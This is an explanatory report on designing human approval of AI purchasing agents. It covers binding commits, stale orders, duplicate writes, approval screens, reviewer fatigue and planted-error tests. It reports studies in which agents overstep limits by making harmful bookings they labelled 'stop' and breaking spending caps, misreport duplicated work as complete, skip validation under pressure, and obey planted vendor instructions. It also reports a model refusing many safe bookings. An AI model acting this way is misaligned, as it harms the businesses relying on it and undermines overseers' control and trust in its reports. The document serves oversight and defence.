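The team then showed some of the models the same pages outside the task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning on, the models labeled 90–97% of the harmful bookings and 9–15% of the safe ones "stop". During the task, however, the same models made 18–51% of the harmful bookings, and 81–89% of those were bookings they labeled "stop" when asked. In most of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model wrote about the conflict in its reasoning and then confirmed the booking anyway.

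Asking the agent in the middle of the task helped much less. When the researchers paused a DeepSeek model just before the final click and asked whether the action should go ahead, harmful bookings fell by only 5 to 12 percentage points. If the decisive fact was in an email the model had read several screens earlier, it answered "stop" in 2% to 14% of harmful cases.

If the manufacturer wants a model's opinion on a draft, it should therefore ask in a separate call with the documents attached, and have software hold the draft whenever the model answers "stop". At SEAM's false-flag rates of 9–15%, this would put between 177 and 296 correct orders on hold each month. However, SEAM is about bookings that endanger someone, so its rates are a poor guide to purchasing.

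In a smaller experiment in the same paper, closer to purchasing, Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety facts with ordinary limits, such as a £250 cap on a tour. When the limit appeared only on screen, the DeepSeek model broke it in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with it. Even when the user stated the limit, the model broke it in 61% of runs without reasoning and 38.5% with it, often mentioning the overspend afterward. A fixed rule would have caught all of these violations.

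The Claude and GPT models rarely made a harmful booking, partly because they often failed to finish even the safe ones. Claude Opus 5.5 made none of the harmful bookings but stopped on about a fifth of the safe ones. A purchasing agent that behaved this way would miss few errors but raise many false flags.

### Tests on invoices and accounts

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks written by accountants, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4%. That is a reason to doubt an agent's drafts, but it doesn't measure how well the agent flags problems in other people's drafts. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents look up information, including fictional payables and receivables in Microsoft's finance software. Its developers improved their own agent alongside the benchmark, so that agent's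 results are less independent.

The most relevant test is an invoice task in *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026). Models had to build an agent that reviews supplier invoices and flags the ones a person should check, and each agent was then tested on 60 new invoices. The score combines the accuracy of the flags, the share of faulty invoices caught, whether the agent named the right type of fault, and the quality of its reasons. The models did not receive the rule for flagging, and the sample data left out several kinds of fault, so they had to question a simulated business user to learn what mattered.

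Two people who did the same job with the help of Claude Opus 4.8 each scored 0.99. The same model working alone averaged 0.72, and its scores varied widely between attempts. People may have done better partly because they asked better questions. Across the benchmark's seven tasks, they drew out 83% of the requirements, compared with 65% for the best model. When the simulated user pressed the models to skip validation, they did so in every case the researchers could measure.

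Srivastava and colleagues also had each model build the agent three times and took the lowest score for each invoice. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on this measure in one setup and 26% in another that added a step for testing and improving its own work. The researchers did not find that the step reliably changed scores across tasks, so the difference may be mostly luck. A company that sees a good demonstration of a flagging agent should test the copy it will install.

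The tests that the models wrote for their own agents were little help. About 65% of the agents reached a near-perfect score on them, usually within a few rounds, but the typical test had only seven or eight examples. At the manufacturer's error rate, eight randomly chosen orders would include no wrong orders about 89% of the time, so an agent that never flagged anything would usually get a perfect score.

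## Making the approval step binding

At the hypothetical manufacturer, a purchasing manager approves a draft by clicking a button, and a minute later another program writes the order to the ERP system. Unless something ties that write to her approval, the company can end up with an order she never approved.

If the agent still has a credential for production, it can place the order for 500 bearings at $19.20 each before she has looked at it. If it can edit the draft after she approves it, the supplier may receive a different order. The purchasing software might also treat the word "approved" as consent to spend $9,600 when she had confirmed only that the bearings fit the machine. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents release, would require every approval to state the kind of decision, the approver's role, the exact version and the time. Under its rules,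 approval of one risk doesn't count as approval of another unless a policy allows it.

Logging the click doesn't solve the problem, because a log describes what has already happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that an entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify the document, the policy version or the steps her approval covered.

### How a guarded commit works

The guarded commit design turns the approval into a record. Only the commit service holds the production credential, and it must check that record before it writes to production.

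When the agent saves its draft at 9:00, a program called the transaction manager opens a transaction for the order. For that transaction, it holds constant the version of the company's approval policy and the current state of the ledger, a list of decisions where software can add entries but never change or delete them. Another program, the validator, checks the planned steps between the draft and the write, and rejects the plan if any route to the write skips the required approval.

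The purchasing manager then sees an evidence snapshot, a fixed copy of the information the policy requires for approval. For the bearings, it might contain the draft, the contract price, the stock level, open orders and any flags. The software keeps the snapshot and records which screen version displayed it, so that an auditor can later reconstruct what the manager saw. The snapshot can't include evidence she gets elsewhere, such as from a phone call to the plant.

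At 11:00 she approves the order. The software adds her decision to the ledger with her identity and authority, the policy version, the time, the snapshot and a hash of the order. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a record, and changing even one digit of the record changes the code.

At 11:01 the commit service finds the ledger entry. It writes the order only if four conditions hold.

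| Condition | What the commit service checks | An order it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the path taken | The steps this order went through include the approval required for that route | An order to a new supplier with only the approval for existing suppliers |
| Same policy and ledger | The decision used the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start | An order approved under last year's spending limits |
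| Identical artifact | The order about to be written has the hash that the approver's decision recorded | An order whose quantity changed after approval |
| Valid reuse or automation | Any earlier decision or automatic rule that replaces a fresh review does apply here | A repeat order that relies on someone who has since lost the authority to approve |

The record of the path comes from the software that runs the workflow, or from signed records of each step. It never comes from the language model, because an agent that skipped the approval could report that it took place.

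The policy condition matters because an agent may follow an outdated rule, such as the old $50,000 invoice threshold. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski et al., 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case in which nobody can tell afterward which version the agent used. A ledger entry that included the policy version would show this. But the condition compares the decision with the policy fixed at the start of the transaction, which may since have changed. If the finance controller lowers the spending limit at 10:00, an order that entered the queue at 9:00 is still checked against the old limit. The manufacturer can prevent this by having the commit service restart any transaction whose policy version is out of date.

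Reusing an approval would let the plant order the same 500 bearings every month after one review. For an approval to be reused, the policy and every detail that matters to the decision must be the same, and the original approver must still have the authority to approve. The software also adds a ledger entry for each reuse, which must point to an original decision and not to another reuse.

All this depends on the transaction manager, the validator, the ledger and the commit service working as specified. If the administrator who runs the agent can also edit the ledger, he can approve his own orders, so the manufacturer should give those jobs to different people.

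#### What the researchers tested

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran the validator on 999 synthetic plans with 333 different branching layouts. In some plans, they left out an approval, used the wrong kind or used one that covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. Because the researchers wrote both the plans and the faults, the result mainly shows that the code does what they intended.

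They also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past decisions: 33,056 on code changes written by agents, 236,532 on translated passages and 1,447 on writing suggestions. The reconstruction reproduced the recorded hash in all 252,386 cases where the data included the reviewed text. None of the data showed whether a reviewer had the authority to decide, so the team made up credentials to test the authority check.

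The study contains little evidence of how the design would perform in use, beyond an estimate of how many reviews a workflow could skip. The researchers did not run it in a live deployment, compare it with an existing approval system or test whether an agent could get around the commit service. They also did not measure whether the approvals were right. If the purchasing manager mistakenly approves 400 boxes of seals, all four conditions still hold and the commit service places the order.

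A company probably can't buy the whole design yet. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that no agent tool, policy checker or workflow engine, as supplied, met all four conditions.

### An order altered after approval

Suppose 30 seconds after the purchasing manager approves the 500 bearings, the agent reads a new production forecast and changes the quantity in the draft to 5,000. The order is now worth $96,000. A commit service that checked only for the status "approved" would place the order. The guarded commit computes the hash of the altered order, finds that it doesn't match the hash in the ledger, and blocks the write.

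The protection depends on when the software computes the hash. If the manager opens the draft at 10:50, the agent changes it at 10:55 and she clicks at 11:00, a hash computed at the click would cover 5,000 bearings she never saw. The manufacturer's software should compute the hash from the version on her screen and send it with the click. The commit service should then read the draft once, hash that copy and write the same copy. If it reads the draft again after checking the hash, the agent could change the draft between the two reads.

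The company also has to decide what goes into the hash. The programs need to write numbers in one standard form, because "500" and "500.00" produce different hashes. The ERP order number has to be left out, since it doesn't exist until the commit. The company might also leave out internal comments, so that correcting a spelling mistake in one doesn't cancel an approval.

ERP systems already have a weaker form of this protection, sending an approved order back for approval after certain changes. In SAP's S/4HANA, a change in the order's total net value triggers this by default, so the order for 5,000 bearings would go back. But administrators can disable that trigger. The published list of triggers includes neither the part number nor the delivery date. Judging by that list, an order for the wrong bearings could keep its approval if they belonged to the same material group and cost the same.

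In Microsoft's Supply Chain Management, requesting a change to an approved order returns it to Draft, and each company sets a rule for which changes need a new approval. Microsoft's *Set up a reapproval rule for purchase orders*, written for an older product, says the workflow automatically approves changes to any field outside the rule. Oracle's *Understanding Field Constants for Approval Processing* says JD Edwards administrators also choose the fields. A hash covers every field except those deliberately excluded, so it also protects fields that an administrator might forget to put on such a list.

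European payment law has a similar rule. The authentication code for an electronic payment must be specific to the amount and payee the customer authorizes, and changing either invalidates the code, according to the text quoted by the European Banking Authority (EBA). The law doesn't specify how to identify the payee, though a bank account number is one way.

The manufacturer has to make the same choice. Its orders contain a supplier number but no bank account number, so the hash of an order still matches after someone changes the account in the supplier record. The hash should therefore cover the account number when the treasurer approves a payment.

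### An unaltered order that has gone stale

An order can also become a mistake without anyone changing it. Suppose the purchasing manager approves the 500 bearings on Friday, just as the commit service goes down for the weekend. By Monday the market price has fallen from $19.20 to $16 per bearing. The order's hash and the policy haven't changed, so all four conditions hold and the company pays $9,600 for bearings that now cost $8,000. This happens because the conditions compare the order with what she approved on Friday and don't check the current price.

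The commit service therefore needs to read production data again just before it writes. The manufacturer might set it up as follows.

| What the service reads again | When it sends the order back |
|---|---|
| Current contract price or quotation | The price differs from the order by more than 2% |
| Stock and open orders for the part | The plant no longer needs the full quantity |
| Supplier record | Someone has blocked the supplier or changed its bank account |
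| Available budget | The order no longer fits |

Without a tolerance, an order for something whose price changes daily might never go through. When the price has moved beyond the tolerance, the order should go back to the purchasing manager as a new draft with the new price. If the service corrected the price and carried on, it would be committing an order that nobody approved.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system with this kind of check. EffectMatch ties each approval to the state of the records when the approval was given. In the paper's example, an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid and the company then blocks the vendor, so the approval no longer permits the change.

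The hard part is choosing which records to include. If the manufacturer included its whole stock table, the next delivery would cancel every approval in the queue. If it included only prices, an order to a blocked supplier would go through. EffectMatch's approvals also expire, which protects against changes to records that nobody listed. Monday's order would have been stopped if its approval had expired at the end of the working day.

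EffectMatch also checks what the write did. In the invoice example, a database trigger (code that runs automatically when a record changes) adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, compares the result with what the application approved, and undoes everything if they differ. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 12 business tasks, with 39 combinations of task and fault. It let every correct run through and caught every fault, although the researchers had chosen the faults themselves.

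Holding a change open like this requires control of the database, so a company that rents its ERP system can usually only read the order back after the commit. Reading it back is still worth doing at the manufacturer, because the email to the supplier stays in the outbox for another minute. If the stored order differs from the approved one, the commit service can stop the email and cancel the order internally.

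### Retrying without ordering twice

A network fault can turn one approval into two orders. Suppose the commit service sends the bearing order to the ERP system at 11:01 and gets no reply. Either the request got lost, or the ERP system created the order and the reply got lost. The service can search the ERP system for the draft's number, as it does after a crash, and resend the order only if it finds nothing.

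That search is not enough, because the first request may still be in progress. In that case the search finds nothing, the service sends the order again, and both requests go through, so the plant gets 1,000 bearings for $19,200.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents make this mistake across 25,930 trials. The agents used simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks while a program introduced faults. The six strongest models produced duplicates at very different rates, depending on the fault.

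| What went wrong | Share of trials with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The write succeeded but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The write succeeded but the service reported an error | 8% |
| The request was still in progress when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

These models usually checked before retrying, which works when a reply is lost but not when the request is still in progress. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the trials with a duplicate, so the manufacturer can't rely on their reports to find duplicates.

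The manufacturer's commit service is an ordinary program, and its duplicate rate could be quite different. But Li also proves that no program, including the commit service, can avoid duplicates by checking alone unless it knows the longest time a request can take.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, which identifies a request as the unique identifier does an outbox message. If a request repeats a key, the receiving system returns the original result. When Li made every simulated service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or used a new key for the retry. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a stalled request produced a duplicate.

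*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. Two genuine orders for the same bearings in one period would share a key, and the ERP system would ignore the second. If the software recomputed the key for a retry in the next period, it would get a different one and could place the order twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute the key from the ledger entry, which avoids both problems because each approval has its own entry.

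Some ERP systems don't accept keys. If the company controls the database, it can require every order to have a different draft number, so that a second write of the same draft fails. Otherwise, the commit service can wait before it searches. In Li's trials, a two-minute wait led to exactly one write in 99% of cases when the delay was fixed at 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait led to exactly one write in only 84% of cases.

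EffectMatch is more cautious and marks the approval as used before it starts the write. A crash then can't lead to a second payment, but the first one may not have gone through, so somebody has to check. This is probably the better way to fail for an ERP system without keys, since a late delivery of bearings usually costs less than a second $9,600 order.

None of these methods helps if the duplicate is created before approval. An agent that gets no reply when it saves a draft may save it again, and the two drafts will receive separate approvals and separate keys. The tool that saves drafts should therefore accept keys too, with the check for possible duplicate orders as a backup.

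### Who may approve

The commit service can enforce rules about who approves if the policy states them. The basic rule is that whoever drafted an order may not approve it, so none of the agent's logins can have an approver's role.

The rule is harder to apply when an approver edits a draft. Microsoft's purchasing workflow gives approvers an "Edit and Approve" option. An approver who uses it to change 40 boxes of seals to 400 has in effect drafted that part of the order, and nobody else has checked it. Oracle's NetSuite doesn't let the current approver edit a blanket purchase order, which covers repeated purchases from one supplier, according to Oracle's *Blanket Purchase Order Approval Workflow States*. The guarded commit allows edits and records the hash of the order before and after, which shows what the approver changed but doesn't get the change reviewed. The manufacturer could let its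 approvers reduce a quantity on their own and have a colleague review every other edit.

A second agent shouldn't count as the approver if the same person controls both agents, because that person could instruct one to approve whatever the other drafts. The manufacturer can still let a second agent flag or reject drafts, since its mistakes would then cause delays rather than purchases.

Software companies have started to let AI reviewers approve some work. In September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators can let its AI reviewer's approval count toward the number required for a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new change to the code cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had started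 letting the same reviewer review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. Before turning approvals on, an administrator should find out whether one Copilot product can approve another's work.

Large orders should need approval from two people. Sage Intacct, an accounting product, can require additional approval for lines with a high value or a high quantity. If the manufacturer sets its limit at $25,000, both the $40,000 order for seals and the $96,000 order for bearings need a second approver. If the limit applies only to single orders, a $60,000 purchase split into three $20,000 orders would avoid the second approval, so the policy should apply the limit to the total of a week's orders to the same supplier.

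If two approvers each independently miss 25% of wrong orders, about 6% of wrong orders get past both. The second approver may check less carefully when she sees that a colleague has already agreed, so the software could hide the first decision until she has made her own. Both decisions must also carry the same hash, or the two people may have approved different versions. The guarded-commit design allows only one decision-maker for each approval, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list joint approvals, with the conflicts of interest they can involve, as an open problem.

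#### The person who asked for the order

Suppose the plant manager asks the agent for bearings and the agent drafts the order for him to approve. He didn't write the draft, and he knows better than anyone in purchasing what the plant needs. If the agent had confused single seals with boxes of seals, he would probably notice that he was about to receive 4,000 seals. But if he typed 5,000 when he meant 500, the draft will match what he typed. And if he plans to sell the bearings privately, nobody else has to approve the order.

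GitHub treats someone who asks Copilot to write a pull request much like the pull request's author. That person can approve the change, but GitHub doesn't count their approval toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it before anyone can merge it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

Microsoft (2026) is developing a different arrangement for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The agent pauses before it uses certain tools and asks for approval in the channel where people use it, such as Teams. Like the permission prompts in coding tools, the request will often go to the person who gave the agent the task, so it would not separate duties at the manufacturer. That person can also approve "for the session", which presumably covers later orders he hasn't seen.

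To use the plant manager's knowledge without relying on him alone, the manufacturer can have him confirm that the draft matches his request before the purchasing manager decides whether to approve it. A small firm might accept the plant manager's approval alone for cheap parts from an existing supplier, but this carries the same risk of fraud as relying on the lone bookkeeper.

Often the agent drafts an order automatically when stock falls below a set level. Whoever set that level or wrote the agent's instructions has the same conflict as a person who asks for an order directly. To enforce the rule, the staging software has to record on each draft the login of the person who started the task or last changed the setting that triggered it. The commit service can then refuse an approval from that login.

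## Giving approvers the means to refuse

The commit service can confirm that the purchasing manager approved an order, but not that she read it. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, although it had assigned a second official to check the entry.

*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, explains how the error happened. A sanctions screen had blocked four payments, totaling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second official also missed the error. A third employee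 noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later.

No money left Citigroup. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* quotes the bank as saying that other controls would have stopped a payment of that size. Citigroup confirmed to Fortune (2025) that the cause was a manual error. An internal report seen by the Financial Times counted 10 such near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, and 13 the year before.

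The news reports don't say what the second official saw. The employee who caught the error was looking at different information, the account balances. A fixed ceiling on the amount field would have caught the error without anyone having to notice it, as one would have at Samsung Securities. The order for 400 boxes of seals is harder to catch because $40,000 is a believable amount for a factory to spend.

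*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch believable errors. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that those checks covered only the basics. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

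Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went to the repair, but they also spent a larger share of those tasks not typing, which suggests they were reading and thinking. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The manufacturer should therefore choose an approver who knows the plant's parts over one who knows the agent.

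### What the approval screen shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

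| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | Those details, the user's original instruction and all earlier events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
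| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, arranged around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers using the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding information, since the log alone accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 points between the first screen and the last. Volunteers found the two fuller screens much more demanding, rating them 43 and 44 on a standard workload scale, compared with 27 for the conventional prompt.

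The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the consequence screen and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The consequence screen may also have led volunteers to approve fewer legitimate requests. The estimated drop is 1.7 points, with an interval from a drop of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. The evidence is a little stronger that the screen saved time, about five seconds per decision. A company that can build only a plain log would still get most of the measured benefit.

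#### Four design principles

The researchers explain their design with an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the company's outside auditor should get "summary totals only". A note from a vendor contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so an approver who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it. The problem is where the file's contents came from, much as in the bearing example, where an email to a second supplier drew on a competitor's quotation.

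The consequence screen follows four principles, which apply equally well to the seal order.

| Principle | On the screen for the invoice file | On the screen for the seal order |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | The instruction to send summary totals only, word for word | The plant's request for 400 seals |
| Show the exact action | The tool, the file and the auditor's address, as software recorded them | 400 boxes at $100 each, $40,000 in total |
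| State the combined consequence | Sending this file would give the auditor a document made from raw invoice rows | 400 boxes of ten would bring 4,000 seals |
| Keep every claim checkable | Links to the two events where the agent selected the rows and made the file | Links to the supplier's catalog page and to past orders, none above 60 boxes |

Under the first principle, the approver doesn't have to remember what someone asked for. When the agent drafts an order because stock has run low, there is no request to quote, so the screen should show the reorder rule and who set it. The second principle keeps the agent's description of its own work from replacing the facts. At the manufacturer, the details on the screen must also come from the version whose hash the commit service will check.

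Under the third principle, the approver does not have to do the arithmetic. The statement describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the approver still has to judge whether it is one. The prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) likewise describe each action without recommending approval.

The fourth guards against incorrect statements. If the supplier record lists the seals as sold singly, the screen will show that 400 units would bring 400 seals, and the purchasing manager will have more reason to approve than with no statement at all. The manufacturer should take the pack size from the supplier's catalog and display "pack size unknown" when none is available. In a separate test, the software behind the consequence screen detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported the other six as unknown. The volunteers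 saw only correct statements, so the study doesn't show how many people would notice a false one.

The consequence screen also didn't help with requests whose problem depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

A clearer screen can give approvers false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the older screen, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent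 had followed a reasonable process. The manufacturer can therefore put the agent's explanation of its order behind a link and give the main space to quantities, prices and sources.

The screen should also show how long the company has left to cancel the order. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, suggests that the prompt show how recoverable an action is. The purchasing manager should spend less time on standard bearings that the supplier takes back than on seals cut to the plant's own drawing.

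### What those rates would mean for 2,000 orders

Purely as an illustration, suppose the purchasing manager performed exactly as the volunteers did.

| Screen | Wrong orders approved, of 30 | Correct orders refused, of 1,970 | Time for 2,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 16.5 | 164 | 9 hours |
| Chronological log | 9.75 | 246 | 21 hours |
| Consequence screen | 7.25 | 279 | 18 hours |

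The 25% miss rate assumed for the manufacturer so far is close to the best of these results. With a conventional prompt, the same approver might miss more than twice as many errors. With the consequence screen, however, she would also refuse 279 correct orders a month. Only about one in 13 of her refusals would be right, and the plant would soon demand a different approver.

These rates may not apply to the manufacturer, mainly because half of the study's requests were unsafe, compared with 1.5% of the manufacturer's orders. Someone who keeps finding problems has a reason to keep looking, and to refuse when unsure. The purchasing manager would probably refuse far fewer correct orders than the volunteers did, and miss more wrong ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend varying their frequency in future studies.

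*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the frequency of errors, but used an AI model as the reviewer. The model reviewed drafts that might contain one wrong financial figure, and its instructions stated how common errors were. When the stated error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of cases, although checking more widely would have caught every error. This is evidence about one model following its instructions, not about people, but it shows how a reviewer can perform well on a test full of errors and stop checking once errors are rare.

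The volunteers also made only 12 decisions each, in about 20 minutes, and had no deliveries or colleagues to worry about. The unsafe requests they reviewed broke a restriction the user had stated, whereas most of the manufacturer's wrong orders are probably simple mistakes. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on human oversight of AI share this weakness because they use artificial checking tasks.

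The time estimates are more useful for planning. At 33 seconds each, 2,000 orders take about 18 hours a month. The 123 flagged orders need another ten minutes each, which adds about 20 hours. The total is a little under two hours per working day, which a purchasing manager could fit around her other duties. However, 33 seconds leaves no time to phone the plant or open a catalog. At the two minutes per order assumed earlier, the total rises to about 87 hours a month, or four hours a day, and the manufacturer needs a second approver or fewer orders to approve.

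### Limits on volume

When prompts are too frequent, people stop answering them individually. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of AI agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, for example by switching on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, such as a script's name but not what it would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

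People usually publish such reports because something went wrong, so the counts don't measure how often approvals fail. Faults in the model contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and faults in the software around it to those in 218, so careless users were not the main problem. Still, Zhong and colleagues argue that users switch off prompts because answering hundreds of them in a session is unbearable.

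Their remedy is to stage the agent's file changes and have the user review the combined result at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without the system, but interrupted the user less with it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still in staging, where the user could reject them. Fewer interruptions leave people more time for each remaining one, but don't by themselves prove that people judge those better.

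The manufacturer's staging area already works this way, because the purchasing manager decides once on each finished order rather than on each step the agent took. She could also see all the day's orders to one supplier on a single page, where duplicates would stand out. The page shouldn't have an "approve all" button, because on a busy afternoon she would be tempted to use it.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a computer simulation to model what happens when one person receives too many decisions. The simulated reviewer catches every problem up to a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the safest policy sent the reviewer 72% of the agent's actions, and 22% of dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer received every action, 39% of dangerous actions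 got through.

That result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers. The percentages are also high because the 125 test actions were deliberately difficult. The model does show how fatigue can make extra approvals harmful, if the assumed curve is roughly right.

Suppose the purchasing manager tired in the same way, with a capacity of 50 orders, and started fresh each morning. She would miss no errors in the first 50 orders and 80% from the 90th onward, although her average over 95 orders would be only about 21%. The manufacturer can put flagged orders first and shuffle the rest, so that the same supplier's orders don't always come last. It can also limit each approver to 50 orders a day, provided that a colleague takes the other 45. Otherwise, the queue grows by 45 orders every day until somebody clears it without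 reading the orders.

A limit on orders per approver also helps against fraud. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among routine ones to tire the reviewer. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who used 50 of them had a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the chance began to rise only after about 100 routine actions. The manufacturer's automatic stop at 200 drafts a day would come too late, but a limit of 50 orders per approver would help.

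### Whether approvers become lax or learn to trust

Approvers may also become more likely to approve changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their own reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth.

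In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either, so size doesn't explain the rise.

The paper offers three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good. They may have approved code to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favor habit, partly because comments per review fell by 22%, most sharply among reviewers whose approvals rose most. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute more to longer queues than to slower reading.

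The comments are weaker evidence than they look. A reviewer usually comments when something needs fixing, so better code would produce fewer comments even if she read every line. The study didn't measure code quality directly, and the agents received updates during those months. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found the same rise in approvals but no decline in how specific or varied the comments were. Reviewers who were approving code without reading it carefully might have written vaguer comments.

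So the rise could reflect laxity, learned trust or both, and the approval rate can't show which. *Let the Agent Do It?* says that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so the approver's behavior can't show which either. To find out, the manufacturer has to give her some orders it knows are wrong and count how many she misses.

### Planted errors

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that the companies building the most advanced AI systems run such a test, planting flaws in their agents' work and reporting the share that gets past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Outside testers have tried this on AI monitors, but according to the paper, nobody has run or published a comparable test of human reviewers. The manufacturer therefore has no published miss rate to compare with its own.

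The finance controller could plant one wrong order a day at a random position in the queue. To create it, the controller would take a real past error, change the part and the supplier, and enter it through the same tool the agent uses. The commit service must keep a list of these planted orders and block them even after approval, or a test could send 400 boxes of seals to the plant. The purchasing manager should know that tests take place, but not which orders are planted.

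One planted error a day makes 21 a month. If she misses five, her measured miss rate is 24%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 45%. After three months at the same rate, the range narrows to between 15% and 36%. That is enough to distinguish a careful approver from one who approves everything, but not to detect a small decline. If her approval rate rises over the year, she has probably learned that the agent is reliable, unless she also misses more planted errors, in which case she has probably stopped looking.

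The tests won't do much to keep her alert. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and across all the tasks a visible failure made no difference. But if vigilance fades after one good result, the effect of a single planted error among 95 orders will wear off within minutes.

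Feedback may help more. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects caught rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice could explain part of that increase. When the purchasing manager approves a test order, it takes little effort to tell her at once that it was a test and what was wrong with it. If several approvers miss the same kind of error, changing the screen is probably more important than training the approvers.

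### Authority to refuse

Approving an order takes one click, but refusing it may start an argument. If the purchasing manager wrongly refuses the seals and the production line stops, the plant manager will remember it, but a wrong approval will look like the agent's mistake. The company therefore has to make refusing about as easy as approving.

When refusing an order, the approver can pick one reason from a short list, such as quantity, price or supplier. A separate option to ask the plant would hold the order without rejecting it, which suits the many cases where the approver is unsure. The order should wait until someone answers, because automatic approval after a day would treat the approver's silence as consent.

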